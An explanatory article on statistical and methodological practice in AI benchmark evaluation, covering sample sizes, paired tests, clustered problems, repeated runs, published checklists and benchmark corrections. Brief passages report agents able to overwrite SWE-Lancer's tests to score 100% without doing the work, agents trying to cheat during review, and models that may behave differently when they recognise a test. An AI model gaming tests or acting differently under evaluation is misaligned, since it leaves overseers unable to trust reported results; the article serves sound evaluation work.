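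Fifty problems are therefore not enough to make the usual formula reliable. A model with a true pass rate of 95% has about an 8% chance of passing all fifty, and the usual interval would then exclude the true rate. The evaluator can fix this without writing more problems by using Wilson's formula. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works with thousands of problems, but they argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse at that size. They deliberately give no exact number below which the usual method fails.

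A model can get a perfect score on fifty problems and still have a failure rate of several percent. If its true failure rate were 5.8%, it would pass all fifty about one time in twenty. When a model passes all n problems, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. To show that an agent damages fewer than 1% of workbooks, an evaluator therefore needs to test it on about 300 workbooks and find no damage in any of them.

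### Published advice on the number of problems

It is hard to find a credible guide that sets fifty as the minimum. Anthropic comes closest. It tells teams starting to test an agent that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are "a great start", because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. If, in a set of 20 tasks, a change makes an agent pass 10 it used to fail and fail none it used to pass, luck would rarely produce such a one-sided result, so 20 tasks are enough to detect an effect that large. Anthropic adds that detecting smaller effects in more mature agents may take larger and harder evaluations.

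Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. This is compatible with Anthropic's advice because Miller's figure is meant for detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models. But very large evaluations can be laborious to run. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, thinks this is why BIG-Bench, a huge collection of tasks, never became very popular even though it was informative.

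In a guide for developers, Anthropic recommends using more questions with automatic grading over fewer questions that people grade carefully by hand. Whether this is right depends on the automatic grader's bias. Near a score of 50%, fifty perfectly graded problems give a typical error of 7 points. A thousand automatically graded problems give a typical chance error of only 1.6 points, plus any grading bias. The larger set is more accurate as long as that bias is below about 7 points. Bias can be that large, since correcting the test on CORE-Bench raised one model's score by 17 points.

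An evaluator's minimum sample size applies separately to each claim. Suppose the fifty workbooks contain ten errors of each of five kinds, and the evaluator reports that Model A does well on missing rows but badly on currency conversions. Each half of that claim rests on ten problems, with a margin of error of up to 31 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

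### One grading standard for all fifty

Uneven grading can turn one sample of fifty into two smaller ones. Suppose a strict program grades 25 of the workbooks and passes 12 (48%), while a lenient model judge grades the other 25 and passes 18 (72%). The total is 30 out of 50, the same 60% as before, but it now averages two different measurements, each with a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

The evaluator cannot tell from these results whether the graders differ. The gap between them is 24 points, with a margin of error of about 26, so the judge may have received easier workbooks. Grading all fifty saved workbooks with both graders would settle this, since any difference would then come from the graders.

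The fifty problems form one sample if a pass means the same thing on each of them. The grading software can differ between problems, since one workbook may need its total checked and another its chart, as long as each check correctly decides whether the agent fixed the error. The problems no longer form one sample if the same work would pass on one and fail on another, for example because the evaluator tightened the rules halfway through.

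### Comparing two models on the same problems

Suppose Models A and B attempt the same fifty workbooks. A passes 30 and B passes 22:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 18 | 12 |
| A fails | 4 | 16 |

A leads by 16 points. On 34 workbooks the models had the same result, which gives no reason to prefer either of them. An exact paired test therefore uses only the other 16, of which A won 12 and B won 4. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is:

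2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1)/65,536 ≈ 0.08

The numbers in brackets count the ways to win 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 of the 16 tosses, and 65,536 is the number of possible sequences. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. By that convention, a 16-point lead on fifty problems is not significant.

The same lead can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how often each model wins:

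| A alone passes | B alone passes | A's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 16 points | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 points | 0.08 |
| 17 | 9 | 16 points | 0.17 |

Six wins to none is the narrowest lead that can be significant on this test, with a p-value of 0.03. Five to none gives 0.06. A lead must therefore be at least 12 points to be significant with fifty problems and one run each, and at least 60 points with ten problems. This is a better argument for fifty than the width of a single score's confidence interval, because most people use scores to compare models.

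Miller compares models by subtracting B's grade from A's on each problem and averaging the differences. The standard error of that average is √(variance of the differences/n), which is 7.8 points in the example, so the interval for A's lead runs from about 1 to 31 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems would give −3 to 35. Comparing the models problem by problem narrows the interval because both tend to score low on the same problems, and the subtraction cancels out this shared difficulty.

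The paired interval just excludes zero, but the exact test did not find the lead significant. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual paired interval is also too narrow for small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian version that accounts for the pairing. When two reasonable methods disagree like this, it is safest to treat the lead as uncertain.

An invented example from Miller shows that counting wins without considering their uncertainty can mislead. A model called Galleon beats another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points on a programming test with 164 questions and by 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, although Dreadnought has more wins and wider margins. The confidence interval for the programming test runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1-point lead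 for Galleon.

If the models attempt separate sets of problems, the evaluator can plan the size of each set with this formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/d²

Here a and b are the models' true pass rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a difference between pass rates of 55% and 45%, the evaluator needs about 390 problems for each model.

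When models attempt the same problems, Miller replaces the middle term with the variance of the difference between the models, which can be estimated from previous results. The advice to have 1,000 questions comes from a worked example with invented but plausible values. With a variance of 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, the formula gives 969 questions.

Luck matters more when an evaluation ranks many models. Suppose ten models all have a true pass rate of 50% and each attempts its own fifty problems. The best of them will score about 61% on average. If they share the problems, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and luck usually raises the top score by less. Before announcing a winner, an evaluator can retest the top few models on new problems.

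### Problems from the same source

The formulas so far treat every problem as independent. Suppose instead that the fifty workbooks come from ten companies, five from each. If an agent cannot cope with one company's layout, it may fail all five of that company's workbooks, and the last four failures add little information. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the "design effect":

effective number of problems = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

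Here m is the number of problems in each group, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if knowing the company doesn't help to predict the result, and 1 if an agent always passes all of a company's workbooks or fails all of them. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the fifty workbooks count as 50/3, or about 17, independent ones. This raises the margin of error near a score of 50% from 14 points to 24.

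Miller measured how much grouped questions increase the standard error in real evaluations of Anthropic's models. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text, and allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large. Its 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%. Because the effect varies so much between evaluations, the evaluator has to measure it.

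Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of taking the same number of problems from fewer sources. GSM-Symbolic contains grade-school mathematics problems, with many versions made from each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded a small model's score. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions of each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

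Software tasks from the same project are much less alike. For a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same code repository, but 40 tasks from two repositories were still only about as informative as 26 chosen at random. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly less noisy than choosing tasks at random, partly because only ten repositories had enough tasks to qualify. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because large repositories no longer had more weight in the average. An evaluator who wants the full benchmark's score would have to correct for that.

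An evaluation with very few groups has too little data to estimate how strongly results within a group are correlated. A common way to compute confidence intervals is to resample whole groups from the results. When Qiu tried this with two repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Qiu then estimated the correlation from earlier results and used it to widen the usual intervals. On the concentrated sets, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time when the score was the ordinary pass rate, but the method worked poorly when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts passed.

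Planning with earlier results can require little data. Results from ten previous submissions to SWE-bench Verified were enough to predict the typical growth in noise to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories, and results from three submissions were nearly as accurate. Individual agents varied, so an evaluator should recalculate the correlation once the new results are available.

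Differences between types of problem don't make the score vary from one version of a test to the next if the evaluator fixes the mix, for example by always including ten missing-row errors and ten currency errors. When Qiu let the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in MATH-500 change from draw to draw, the usual intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time. When Qiu fixed the mix, this rose to 99%.

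### Running each problem several times

Repeated runs reduce the noise from an agent's own inconsistency, but they can't show how it would do on other workbooks. Miller separates the two kinds of variation:

variance of the score = (variance between problems + run-to-run variance/K)/n

Here K is the number of runs per problem. Suppose that the model's chance of passing varies evenly across the problems, from 0 on the hardest to 1 on the easiest. The variance between problems is then 1/12 and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6. Applying the formula gives these typical errors:

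| Design | Total runs | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 problems, once each | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 problems, four times each | 200 | 5.0 points |
| 200 problems, once each | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 50 problems, any number of times | No limit | Never below 4.1 points |

For the same number of runs, new problems reduce the error more than repeats do. Repeats may still be better if running an agent is cheap and writing a good problem takes an expert several days.

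The evaluator must average the runs for each problem before calculating the standard error. Treating 50 problems with four runs each as 200 independent results would give a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 5.0. This is the same mistake as ignoring groups, because the runs of one problem form a group.

Running the test several times can make it much easier to detect a difference between two models. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference the test would usually detect fell from 13.2 points with one run to 7.5 with ten. With fifty problems and the same assumptions, the figures would be about 26 points and 15.

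How much repeated runs help also depends on the agent. Suppose one agent always passes the same 30 of 50 workbooks, while another has a 60% chance of passing each one. Both average 60%, and with a single run their scores have the same typical error, about 7 points. With five runs, the first agent's error stays at about 7 points because every run gives the same result, while the second agent's falls to about 3 points.

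This difference also matters to a buyer, who can have people check the kinds of workbook that the consistent agent always fails. Researchers at Princeton University make this point in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and they want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an option. In their study of 14 models, with five runs per task, they found that accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024 but that overall reliability, which includes consistency between runs, had improved only slightly.

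Miller advises against making the model always choose its most likely words as a way to avoid repeated runs. If a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, removing the randomness makes it always answer correctly where that chance was above 50% and incorrectly elsewhere. This eliminates the run-to-run variance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce that. Removing the randomness can also shift the average score, so the evaluator would be measuring a different system.

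For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, the evaluator can avoid repeating each question by using the probability that the model gives to the right option as its score. In the example with evenly spread difficulty, this removes two thirds of the variance. When Anthropic summarised Miller's advice in its *statistical approach to model evals*, it knew of no open-source evaluation software that offered this method.

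### A fixed test or a wider skill

The uncertainty to report depends on whether the claim is about these fifty workbooks (benchmark accuracy) or about workbooks like them (generalized accuracy). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) develops this distinction. For benchmark accuracy, chance error comes only from variation between runs, and the evaluator can make it as small as they like by repeating the runs enough times. For generalized accuracy, the choice of problems also causes error.

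Suppose a company owns only 60 workbooks of this kind and tests the agent on 50 of them, chosen at random. If the claim is about those 60, only ten results are unknown. Multiplying the variance by 1 − 50/60 lowers the typical error from 7 points to about 3. The rule of fifty is for scores meant to describe a much larger stock of problems, which is how most people read them.

Keller and colleagues also test a way to get more precision from the same data, called a generalized linear mixed model. In simplified form, it assumes:

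log(chance of passing/chance of failing) = model's ability − problem's difficulty

The method treats the problems as random draws from a wider population and estimates how much their difficulty varies. It needs results from several models or several runs, because a single pass or failure on a problem cannot show whether the result reflects the problem's difficulty or chance.

The researchers applied the method to 22 models and three benchmarks. In NIST's example from the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the usual formula made the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide because it counted the choice of questions as a source of error. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated runs narrowed the intervals and the mixed model narrowed them further. The extra precision depends on assumptions, such as the form of the equation, that the evaluator can partly check against the data.

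The estimated difficulties can also help find faulty problems. On GPQA Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

### When fewer problems are enough

One argument against a fixed minimum is that some methods can predict scores from very few problems. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used 55 of the models to estimate each question's difficulty and the abilities it draws on, then tested their method on the other ten. For each of these, the method selected one question at a time, based on the model's answers so far. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores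 on 112 tasks from which it had not yet used any of the model's answers, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

By comparison, 16 random problems from a single task would give an average error of about 10 points when the score is near 50%, and would not directly measure the other 111 tasks. The method does better because models' results on different tasks are strongly related. It also favours the most informative questions, which are those the model has an intermediate chance of passing.

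Questions also vary in how many tokens they use. One long task about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens per question as a set about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues accounted for this, the method needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reach the same accuracy.

The 16 questions are enough only because the method also uses about six million earlier answers from other models. Someone evaluating models on a new set of workbooks has no such data. Going from 16 questions to 128 lowered the average error only from just under 7 points to just under 6, so much of the remaining error doesn't come from the small number of questions. An average error that large is also too large to rank models that are a few points apart. A prediction based on other models could be badly wrong for an unusual one, such as a model trained mostly on spreadsheets. The method suits a developer who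 wants a quick, rough profile of each new version of a model.

The cost of long tasks is a stronger reason to use fewer than fifty problems. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students and experienced lawyers labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million, nearly $4,000 per contract. MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and running an agent on one of them can take many hours. If each problem costs thousands of dollars, an evaluator may reasonably stop at 20.

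High costs don't make the chance error smaller, though. With 20 pass-or-fail problems and a score near 50%, the typical error is 11 points. Partial credit can reduce it. If each task is graded from 0 to 100 and the grades have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error in the average of 20 tasks is about 4.5 points. The report then has to say that the average measures progress through the tasks rather than the share the agent completes. The evaluator can also spend more of the budget on varied tasks and less on repeats, and should publish the interval with the score.

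One problem is enough to support some claims. If an agent breaks into a well-protected test server once, without help or an unintended shortcut, it has shown that it can do so at least sometimes. The evaluator should read the transcript to rule out a leak or a lucky guess. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* warns that one success doesn't establish reliability, but someone assessing a danger may not need reliability. An agent that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

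Estimating that 2% again requires a large sample. One success in fifty attempts gives a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 10.5%. At the bottom of that range, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and at the top, success would be almost certain. A single success can show that an ability exists, but fifty failures can't rule it out, because they are still consistent with a success rate of nearly 6%.

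## Published checklists and the evidence that they improve evaluations

Several groups have collected these checks into checklists. Some are for people who build a benchmark, and others are for people who run an existing one.

### Who wrote the checklists

Wei, who built the benchmark MGSM while at Google, offers an informal list of seven mistakes: too few examples, errors in the problems, results that are too complicated, too much work to run, a task that researchers don't care about, incorrect grading and quick saturation. Wei considers an evaluation successful if researchers trust it and use it in papers that report breakthroughs. This criterion measures popularity as much as accuracy, though errors can lead researchers to abandon an evaluation. Wei gave up on the Natural Questions benchmark once GPT-4 was so good that, when its answer didn't match the answer key, the key was more likely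 to be wrong.

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, drew 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and used them to score 24 benchmarks. Sixteen were for foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) and eight for other kinds of AI. The abstract of the conference version gives different counts. The criteria cover a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance, and range from defining the ability under test to naming a contact person.

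Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used agent benchmarks. It has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. Many of the outcome items apply to only one grading method, so someone who grades with software tests can skip those about model judges.

The checklist from Bean and colleagues has 27 items under eight recommendations, based on their review of 445 benchmarks. It focuses on construct validity. Evaluators should define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative problems and study the models' errors.

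These four are voluntary, but contributors must complete Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* to add a new test to its shared library. They must submit a summary of the test's quality, an analysis of transcripts for each model, and a report on whether the name, the dataset and the scoring are valid. The check on the name would catch a test called "spreadsheet auditing" that only measures the repair of known errors. AI agents can carry out many of the checks, but a human maintainer also reviews the code before accepting it.

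Two official documents are mainly about running existing benchmarks. NIST published the first, AI 800-2, in January 2026 for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It still appears to be a draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, but guidance published in July still linked to the January version. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability an objective as well as capability. Other NIST guidance is also in draft. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers assessments tailored to one organisation's needs, and a document on "uplift", the extent to which AI helps people do something, is open for comment until February 2027.

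The second official document is the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as the network's first such document. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It does not cover building new tests, testing agents or interpreting results, although many of its practices also apply to agents.

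### What the checklists cover

The table compares five of the checklists. "Difficulty" includes whether problems can be solved, whether a model can pass them by guessing and whether the test is saturated.

| Checklist | Clarity | Difficulty | Contamination | Tools and software | Grading | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | At least 1,000 |
| Reuel and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No minimum; report statistical significance |
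| Zhu and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No minimum; report statistical significance |
| Bean and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No minimum; justify the number |
| International network | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No minimum; calculate the number needed |

The checklists cover task clarity less directly than the other topics. Zhu and colleagues want the prompt to state the answer format and the tool versions, and the international network suggests rewording instructions that prove ambiguous. These measures would not reliably expose a hidden requirement, such as the word "Revised" in cell A1. To find one, an evaluator needs something like METR's rule that a second person solve each problem blind.

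Only Wei sets a minimum number of problems. Reuel and colleagues list, but do not score, the consideration that a benchmark should reliably detect an improvement of 1%. In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points took 969 questions. Detecting a difference of 1 point under the same assumptions takes nine times as many, or about 8,700, and few agent tests could be that large.

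### How existing benchmarks scored

Reuel and colleagues gave each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion and treated an average of 10 as reasonably good. At least two of them reviewed each benchmark and agreed on its scores. The averages were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks came with no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and another four had a script that reproduced only some of those results.

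For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers also gave readers no way to judge the noise in a score, because they neither ran the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their larger sample came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The two results are not directly comparable, because Reuel and colleagues favoured well-known benchmarks and also gave credit for repeated runs. Either choice could explain why a larger share of their benchmarks passed.

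Confidence intervals also assume that the problems were drawn at random. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their problems, and 39.3% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get.

Agent benchmarks did no better on reporting. Zhu and colleagues found that none of the ten they assessed met every reporting item, and that the makers of eight had not acknowledged weaknesses in the design or implementation.

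An expert's opinion of a benchmark can differ from its checklist score. MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored 5.5, the lowest of the 24 benchmarks, while the science test GPQA scored 11.0. Yet Wei lists MMLU among the most successful evaluations of recent years and finds GPQA hard to use because its scores vary with the prompt. Wei judges whether researchers adopt a test, whereas Reuel and colleagues judge how well its makers designed, documented and maintained it. Reuel and colleagues did not assess whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, because that would require experts in each subject.

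### The repair of CVE-Bench

These reviews show that many benchmarks fall short of the checklists, but not that following one would make a benchmark more accurate. The most direct evidence of improved accuracy comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security holes in websites. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, fixed the faults they found and compared agents' success rates before and after.

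One repair fixed the grading of an attack in which the agent makes a database pause and works out the database's contents from the delay. The grader had passed any attempt that put the pause command in the database's log, even if the command never ran, which raised measured performance by 32.5%.

Zhu and colleagues report a 33% reduction in overestimation "in absolute terms", meaning percentage points. The figure appears to be the 32.5% from the first repair, rounded up. Their abstract omits "in absolute terms", so a reader could easily misunderstand it. If an agent scored 60% before the repair, a drop of 33 percentage points would leave it with 27%, while a drop of 33% of its score would leave it with 40%. A reader might also think that the checklist removed only a third of the error.

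Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement, so there is little doubt that the faults were real. It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to the checklist, because the same team wrote it, applied it and measured the result, and did not compare itself with a team that spent as long looking for faults without a checklist. A better test would give the checklist to a randomly chosen half of a group of benchmark developers and have independent reviewers count the faults in everyone's work.

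### What human reviewers missed in Terminal-Bench 2.0

Careful review can still miss gaps in a task's tests. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review, as well as a check in which an agent tried to cheat. Gabor then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task and asked it to rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. Claude gave fourteen tasks a 3 and one a 2.

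Gabor judged two of these 15 tasks sound and could not assess three. In one of the two false alarms, Claude wrongly thought the tests left out some unusual cases. In the other, it objected that an agent could pass with 90% accuracy, although the instructions set that threshold.

The original reviewers were not necessarily careless, since they did their work before Opus 4.5 was released. The post discloses that Gabor had a fellowship at Fulcrum, which makes a system for audits of this kind.

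Of the 15 flagged tasks, 2 were false alarms and Gabor could not judge another 3, so the false-alarm rate was between 13% and 33%. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers judged 13% of the problems flagged by the automated filter to be false alarms, and the researcher who worked with AI agents judged 30% to be. The two audits looked for different kinds of fault, so the similarity between these ranges may be a coincidence.

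False alarms waste some of the reviewers' time, but missed faults stay in the benchmark. Neither audit measured how many faults were missed. Gabor thought the tasks rated 4 or 5 were generally fine, and OpenAI did not review the problems that its filter had let through. Models can overlook faults. When Alexander planted seven faults in a data science project, one at a time, only one substantially changed the models' grades.

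An evaluator can estimate the miss rate in the same way, by planting faults in sound problems before the audit. In the workbook evaluation, these could include a hidden requirement, a wrong value in the list of expected changes and a workbook without an error. If the evaluator plants 20 faults and the auditing model finds 15, the estimated miss rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 47%. The planted faults need to be as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to ensure.

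Gabor would also like conferences to require sample data with every benchmark paper, so that peer reviewers can check the problems for faults. This could expose private problems to contamination, unless the benchmark also has a public set for inspection.

### Objections to checklists

A checklist can reward people for meeting the easy criteria. Reuel and colleagues admit that developers could game their scores, because every criterion has equal weight. One of their 14 design criteria is a validated method of automatic grading. A benchmark with full marks on the other 13 and none on this one would still average 13.9 out of 15 for design, far above the 10 that counts as reasonably good, even though its grades may be wrong.

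Reuel and colleagues argue that even a developer who meets only the easy criteria will have a better benchmark than one who meets none. That is true of criteria such as clear documentation, but documentation cannot make up for a broken grader. SWE-Lancer let agents overwrite its tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. A benchmark with this flaw could still meet nine of the ten task-validity items on the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. Evaluators should therefore treat some items as requirements for publication instead of adding them into a total score.

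The lack of controlled evidence matters more for checks that take more work. Running an agent that does nothing takes almost no effort and can expose a serious fault, so it is worth doing without a trial to prove its value. Paying three experts to review every problem is harder to justify, especially since 82 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified passed such a review and later turned out to be faulty.

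Checklists are particularly hard for small teams to complete. Reuel and colleagues worry that the criterion of involving subject experts may disadvantage researchers with less money and fewer connections. The international network says it is still an open question which items evaluators should prioritize when they lack the resources to complete them all. Inspect Evals calls its own checklist too heavy for most changes to the library and advises contributors against doing all the work without AI agents.

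For large evaluations, Inspect Evals lets contributors analyse a random sample of 100 transcripts instead of all of them. If a fault affects 3% of the transcripts, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If it affects 0.5%, the chance is only about 39%. A sample of this size is therefore large enough to find common faults, provided that the reader recognises them, but too small to rule out rare ones.

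Some criteria also conflict. Wei considers a single overall score critical and thinks the first version of the HELM benchmark had far too many measures. Bean and colleagues want evaluators to measure each component of an ability separately. An evaluator can do both by publishing an overall score along with a score for each component, but each component then needs enough problems of its own. Zhu and colleagues encourage developers to publish their data and also to prevent contamination, which usually means keeping some of the data private.

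Bean and colleagues accept that practical trade-offs will prevent some benchmarks from satisfying every item. They recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item. Readers can then compare the explanations with the benchmark, which makes box-ticking easier to spot.

### What to publish with a score

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, sets out what readers need in order to interpret a result. Applied to the workbook evaluation, it might look like this:

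| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and intended use | To help a buyer choose an agent that corrects workbooks with a known error |
| Method, and how people checked it | A program compares every cell with the expected workbook; an accountant regraded 20 passes and 20 failures |
| System and settings | Model A's exact version, the scaffold, the tools and the limits |
| Result and uncertainty | 30 of 50, or 60%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72% |
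| Limitations | Every workbook had one error and the request mentioned it, so the score says little about auditing |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator sells accounting software that uses Model A |
| What the evaluator withheld | 25 workbooks, kept private to detect contamination in later models |

ISED wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model gets 87 right, but its interval overlaps the first model's, so there may be no statistical reason to think it is better.

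That conclusion is right for this example, but overlapping intervals are not a reliable test when both models answer the same questions. If the second model scored 90, its interval would be about 83% to 94%, which still overlaps with the first. But if it correctly answered the same 83 questions as the first model and seven more, the exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.016, so the lead would be significant. Readers can run this test only if the evaluator publishes each model's result on every question. If the questions are private, the evaluator can still publish the results under anonymous question numbers.

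Evaluators should also report known faults. Zhu and colleagues recommend that evaluators estimate the effect of any fault they cannot remove, for example by checking a random sample of the answer key. The international network adds that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators should report any transcripts in which the model writes that it thinks it is being tested, although a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

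Evaluators can write much of the report before the run. The international network calls this preregistration and regards it as best practice. The evaluators plan the experiments, draft the report and have both approved before they start work with the model. This makes them less likely to choose a scoring rule because it gives a result they like.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about making weapons or instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, so ISED proposes different versions for different readers. The public version would describe how the evaluators made and validated the dataset, perhaps with some invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the developer could get the full details of a weakness in order to fix it.

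Evaluators may also withhold problems to prevent contamination. ISED notes that nobody has settled how many to hold back, but suggests it has to be a large share. A developer could use the published problems to generate similar ones for training, which would also help a model on the private problems.

ISED expects more evaluators to use standard report templates, which make results easier to compare, but warns that rigid requirements could encourage gaming or hold back new methods.

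### Correcting a benchmark after release

Readers will sometimes find faults that the evaluator missed. Gabor thinks it is unreasonable to expect a new benchmark to have no errors. Gabor proposes small numbered updates and wants developers to treat a benchmark like open-source software, where anyone can report a fault or submit a fix.

The benchmark maintainer who objected to such updates adds that complex agent tests take a long time to run and that a benchmark is useful largely because it stays the same.

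However, old scores are worth preserving only if they compared models fairly. After Zhai and colleagues corrected Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 went from third to first among three leading models on the questions that had changed. Keeping the old version would have kept scores comparable over time, but the models' ranking on those questions would have been wrong.

The work needed to correct an evaluation depends on what changes. If the evaluator deletes a faulty problem, anyone with the results for each problem can recalculate the old scores. If only the grader changes, the evaluator can regrade saved submissions. The evaluator needs to run the models again only if the instructions, files or tools change.

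Suppose the evaluator rewrites the requests for six of the fifty workbooks, and the developer has already withdrawn an old model, C, so it can't be run on the new requests. The evaluator can still compare C with a new model, D, on the 44 unchanged workbooks, where C passed 28 (64%) and D passes 33 (75%). D also passes five of the six rewritten ones, for a total of 38 out of 50 (76%). Comparing that 76% with C's old score on all fifty would mix D's improvement with the effect of the rewrites.

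Version numbers help people avoid this mistake. Reuel and colleagues recommend marking small changes, such as removing a faulty prompt, at the task level and releasing a new version of the benchmark for larger ones. The international network suggests three-part numbers such as 1.0.0. The first part changes when the design changes significantly, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when a bug is fixed. Even a bug fix can change the scores, so a published score should include the full version number.

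Evaluators can also limit the disruption by collecting fault reports and releasing the corrections together, perhaps twice a year. They should correct urgent faults, such as a leaked answer key, before the next scheduled release, and can post a notice on the benchmark's page to warn readers until then. Reuel and colleagues want developers who stop maintaining a benchmark to state on its official pages that it is retired.
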